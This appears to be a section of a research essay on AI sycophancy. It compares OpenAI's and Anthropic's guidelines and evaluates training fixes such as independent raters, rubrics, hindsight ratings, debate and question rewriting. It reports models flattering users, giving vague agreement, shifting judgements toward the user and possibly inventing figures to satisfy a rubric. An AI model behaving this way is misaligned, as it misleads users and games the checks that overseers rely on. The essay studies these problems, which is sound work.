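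OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which includes the model being truthful about what it is uncertain of. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

These two values can conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against two opposite mistakes. The first is a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate. The second is a model that privately decides what someone really wants, or what society should choose, and so replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences that the user may have overlooked, such as regret after sending an angry email,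 and then leave the decision to the user. The noncommittal reply to the investor leaves the decision to them but doesn't raise any such consequences.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, comes closer to describing noncommittal agreement. Anthropic asks Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear, to examine ideas critically instead of offering empty validation, and to avoid deliberate vagueness. Claude may decline to answer if it does so openly. On divisive political questions, it should give balanced information, and it should generally not volunteer its own opinion where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state it plainly.

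OpenAI bases restraint on the user's freedom to decide, while Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or mediator who serves people on every side. More broadly, Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as relying on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic on character and virtue. Both approaches lead to much the same reply to the investor's question, a frank warning that leaves the choice to the user.

However, written norms don't guarantee the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5 and later models follow the Spec more consistently than earlier ones. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

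### When to withhold an opinion

The best argument for reticence on divisive questions is that a single model reaches so many people. People who dislike a columnist's views on abortion can read a different columnist, but a popular model could lean the same way in millions of conversations, often without the user noticing. The employees and raters who shaped that leaning don't represent everyone it would influence. On a question that depends on values, a model can give the strongest reasons on each side and let the user weigh them.

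This argument doesn't extend to facts that some people find unwelcome. Large studies have found no link between the measles vaccine and autism, and a model that presented this as a matter of opinion would misinform the user. Whether governments should make childhood vaccination compulsory, however, depends partly on how people weigh liberty against public health. A model can separate the factual part of a dispute from the part about values, and be reticent only about the values.

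Users also need to know when the model is withholding an opinion, because they often take a neutral reply as agreement. A model that responds to someone's view on abortion with "your feelings about this are valid" can seem to agree, so "I'd rather not give my own view on abortion" is clearer.

The investor's question gives the model little reason to hold back. It doesn't divide political camps, the user has asked for a judgement, and the main risk is clear from the facts in the message. A reply that disagrees could be:

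> I can see why you want to back your friend, but I wouldn't put in all your savings. Many new restaurants close early, and nothing you've told me makes this one sure to survive. If it closed, you'd have no savings left, and you probably couldn't sell your share before then. A smaller amount you could afford to lose would still help your friend. I'd reconsider if you have other money to live on, or if your friend has run a similar restaurant and its accounts show steady profits.

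This reply makes a recommendation, gives reasons for it and lists facts that would change it, but leaves the decision to the user. Whether training would favour it over "take the step that feels right" depends on how developers score the two replies.

### Raters who did not write the prompt

One option is to have strangers, rather than the users who asked, rate the replies. Strangers have no personal stake in defending a user's friend or plan. If the author-coupling conjecture is right, they should reward agreement less than users do.

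The evidence is indirect. Crowdworkers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study showed no preference for agreement with other people's opinions, but participants whom Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked to imagine being the user preferred affirming replies. Asking raters to imagine being the user may therefore bring back much of the bias that independent raters should remove.

Even a small remaining bias matters under strong optimization. Suppose users give agreement a bonus of 0.5 and strangers give it 0.1. If β is 0.1 and the model initially agrees half the time, training on users' ratings would raise agreement to over 99%, and training on strangers' ratings would still raise it to 73%.

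A developer could go further and remove the user's opinion from the message before showing it to raters. The raters would then see only that someone is considering putting all their savings into a friend's restaurant. "Take the step that feels right" would be harder to mistake for an answer, because raters wouldn't know which step the user hoped to take. Nobody has tested whether this works.

One disadvantage of independent raters is that they know less about the user's life. They may prefer a stern lecture because they don't have to live with its consequences. They also have their own political opinions, so on contested policy the choice of raters partly determines which replies get rewarded. A panel drawn from several sides would reduce that problem, but comparisons from a divided panel can favour a compromise reply, as happens with a Borda count.

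### Scoring reasons separately from liking

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or an AI judge applies to a reply one at a time. It lets a developer reward reasons and specific content even when raters don't enjoy them. A simple rubric for the investor's question might have four criteria, each worth a quarter of a point.

| Criterion | Noncommittal reply | Reply that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
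| Acknowledges what matters to the user | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a recommendation | No | Yes |
| Gives reasons based on the user's situation | No | Yes |
| Identifies facts that would change the advice | No | Yes |
| Total | 0.25 | 1 |

Suppose raters score how much they like each reply, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and give the noncommittal reply 0.8 and the one that disagrees 0.5. If the raters' score and the rubric score each get half the weight, the reply that disagrees leads by 0.75 to 0.525. It stays ahead as long as the raters' score gets less than about 71% of the weight.

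Criteria like these can improve or worsen what a model learns. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that comparisons favouring clear replies made a model less indirect, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a judge that emphasized empathy made a model slightly more sycophantic.

AI judges can apply some detailed criteria fairly well. *Pushback in a Haystack* used Gemini 3.5 Flash to find phrases in which a model refuted, questioned, praised or confirmed a false statement. In English, Gemini's chance-corrected agreement with native speakers was 0.78, close to the 0.82 between two native speakers. In Yoruba, the figures were 0.67 and 0.89, so a reward based on such labels would be less reliable there.

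A policy can learn to satisfy a rubric without improving its advice. For example, it could invent a failure rate for restaurants on the user's street, and a judge who didn't check the figure would give it credit for offering a specific reason. A well-argued case for investing everything would also meet all four criteria. That impartiality is useful for questions of values, but someone still has to check the facts and reasoning in answers to the investor's question.

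The criteria must also fit the question. A rubric that always required a recommendation would push a model to take sides on abortion. On questions of contested values, a better criterion is whether people on each side would accept the reply's account of their reasons. On questions that the evidence can't settle, the rubric should give credit for explaining what is unknown and why.

### Feedback after the consequences

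Ratings given right after a conversation reward replies that feel good in the moment. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update shifted the aim from helping customers to pleasing them immediately. A developer could instead ask users for ratings after they know how things turned out, or show raters a simulated outcome before they score the reply.

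Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed the simulated version in *RLHS*. They argue that ordinary raters must predict how useful a reply will be, so a model can raise its score by making them too optimistic. Showing raters a plausible outcome before they score a reply makes their scores depend less on the model's claims. In tests on shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and course advising, models trained with simulated hindsight served users' goals better than models trained on immediate feedback.

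In the investor's case, ratings given in hindsight can help or harm, depending on how developers collect them. Suppose the restaurant has a 30% chance of closing within two years. An investor who gets the noncommittal reply puts in everything, and an investor who gets the disagreeing reply puts in a small amount. Two years later, both rate the advice.

| Reply | Rating if the restaurant survives | Rating if it closes | Average rating |
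|---|---|---|---|
| Noncommittal | 0.8 | −3 | −0.34 |
| Disagrees | 0.2 | 1 | 0.44 |

The reply that disagrees does better on average because it prevents a rare but serious loss. But if raters saw only one outcome and just picked the better reply, they would pick the noncommittal one 70% of the time, since the restaurant usually survives. Developers would therefore need to collect ratings of how much the outcome mattered, or show each rater a realistic range of outcomes. A rater who saw ten simulated outcomes, three of them closures, could consider the risk of closure instead of judging the replies by a single outcome.

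Real outcomes take years, and users see only the consequences of the choice they made. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people trusted the affirming model more, so the original flattery may also affect users' later ratings. Simulated outcomes are quick to produce, but a simulator that makes the same optimistic assumptions as the user will mostly predict success. Neither kind of outcome can settle a disagreement about values.

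### Debate before a judge

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which made the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Training rewards the winner, so each model has a reason to point out the other's errors and omissions. The hope is that a judge who couldn't answer a question alone can still recognize which argument survives criticism.

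A noncommittal reply should do badly in a debate, because an opponent can point out that it doesn't answer the question. To argue against the disagreeing reply, an opponent would have to dispute its reasons, for example by showing that the investor could sell the stake easily. The judge would learn something relevant whichever side won.

The clearest evidence comes from questions that do have an answer key. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Much of that improvement may come from the judges learning what was in the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used AI judges.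 When these judges had the same information as the debaters, results were mixed on whether they did better with a debate than by answering directly.

The investor's question differs from those in both experiments because the person asking has most of the private information, such as their other income and the friend's record. On moral and political questions, judges may reward the side they already support. Social pressure can also change AI judges' verdicts, as it did in *Jagged Judges*. If judges reward persuasion more than accuracy, training will make models more persuasive. No experiment has measured whether debate reduces noncommittal agreement.

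### Keeping the spread of opinion

A reward model can also predict a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score, as in the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. If half of investors value the warning at 3 and half at −1, the average of 1 hides the split, whereas a distribution lets a developer see it and investigate why people disagree. If the investors who are grateful for the warning have no other savings and those who resent it do, the language model should ask about savings before it gives firm advice.

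On a question such as abortion, two peaks in the raters' scores would suggest that one verdict can't satisfy both groups and that a balanced reply may be better. But scores for a correct statement about vaccines could also have two peaks, so the shape of the distribution doesn't distinguish a conflict of values from a factual dispute. Developers still need evidence about the subject before they decide whether the model should take a position.

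They also have to decide how to use the distribution, since ranking replies by a low quantile would again favour the noncommittal one. Their estimate of it may be wrong, because current reward models are poor at predicting which replies will divide raters.

### Disagreement that people accept

People often dislike being told they are wrong, so any signal that includes human approval will penalize corrections. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* provides evidence that wording a correction with conversational receptiveness can reduce this penalty without changing the verdict. Conversational receptiveness means showing willingness to engage with someone's view, for example by acknowledging it and pointing out areas of agreement.

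The researchers took 100 replies that told a Reddit poster they were in the wrong, half written by people and half by models. Language models then rewrote each reply to be more receptive while keeping the verdict, and the length hardly changed. The 200 participants, none of whom had written the posts, each compared five pairs.

| Measure | Human replies | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality rating (seven-point scale) | 1.50 | 0.13 |
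| Preference for the rewrite as the reply the poster would listen to (−2 to 2) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Preference for its writer as a source of personal advice (−2 to 2) | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong also preferred the rewrites, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain the result. But the gain for model replies was small, probably because those replies were already much more receptive than the human ones. The gain was also well below the 0.46-point advantage that affirming replies had in the live chats studied by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The two experiments differed in many ways, but the comparison suggests that politer wording alone won't make a model's disagreement as popular as agreement. The rewrites may also have been more fluent, and participants only predicted whether posters would listen.

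Asking a model to be more receptive can change its judgement as well as its tone. The researchers compared how much a model blamed the poster when the poster told the story and when the story was told in a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither version overall, and a higher score means it is easier on the poster when the poster tells the story. When told to be receptive, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 0.49 to 0.54. At 0.56, the share of posts on which Claude was easier on the poster in the first-person version was 12 percentage points larger than the share on which it was harsher.

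The researchers largely avoided this shift by having the model write its reply first, then revise the wording while keeping the original judgement. Claude's score rose only to 0.48 and Gemini's to 0.50, and both became much more receptive. The researchers changed only the prompting, but the result suggests a way to build a training reward. One grader could check that the revised reply keeps the first draft's judgement, and another could score how well it engages with the user.

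Developers also need to be careful about penalizing social sycophancy, because standard measures of it count validation, indirectness and positivity, among other things. When the researchers rewrote human comments to be more receptive, the rewrites scored higher on these measures, even though the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. A model trained to lower its score might learn, without giving firmer advice, to drop sentences like "I can see why you want to back your friend", which help the user listen.

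However, some receptive wording weakens a message. Receptive speakers often hedge, and *Pushback in a Haystack* found that English and German readers reliably corrected false beliefs only after an explicit refutation. The reply to the investor therefore acknowledges the friendship but states "I wouldn't put in all your savings" without a hedge.

### Questions instead of statements

The wording of the user's message also affects how much a model agrees. For *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into statements of different strength. They then compared replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI judges scored each reply out of 15 for excessive agreement, flattery, avoidance of disagreement and two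 similar faults.

Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. Scores rose further when the user expressed a belief and were highest for firm convictions. "I am convinced" also produced more sycophancy than "the user is convinced". Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from how sycophancy was measured, because a plain question contains no opinion for the model to endorse.

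Dubois and colleagues then tested whether turning a statement into a question would help. The estimates in the table come from their statistical model and are meaningful only relative to each other.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it directly | 1.13 |
| The model answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrote it as a question and then answered | 0.16 |
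| One model rewrote it and another answered the question | −0.55 |

The last method worked best, perhaps because the answering model never saw the user's opinion. Rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and much less than turning the statement into a question.

The investor's message already contains a question, but also the claim that the restaurant is sure to survive. A neutral version would be "How risky is it to put all of one's savings into a friend's new restaurant?" The rewrite must keep the relevant facts. If the investor had mentioned a large pension or the friend's successful first restaurant, removing those details along with the optimism would make the advice worse.

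Developers could use the same idea in training by rewarding a model for giving the same advice whether or not the user states an opinion. Dubois and colleagues changed only prompts, so they didn't test this. Developers would also need to reward content separately, because a model could earn the consistency reward by always being vague.
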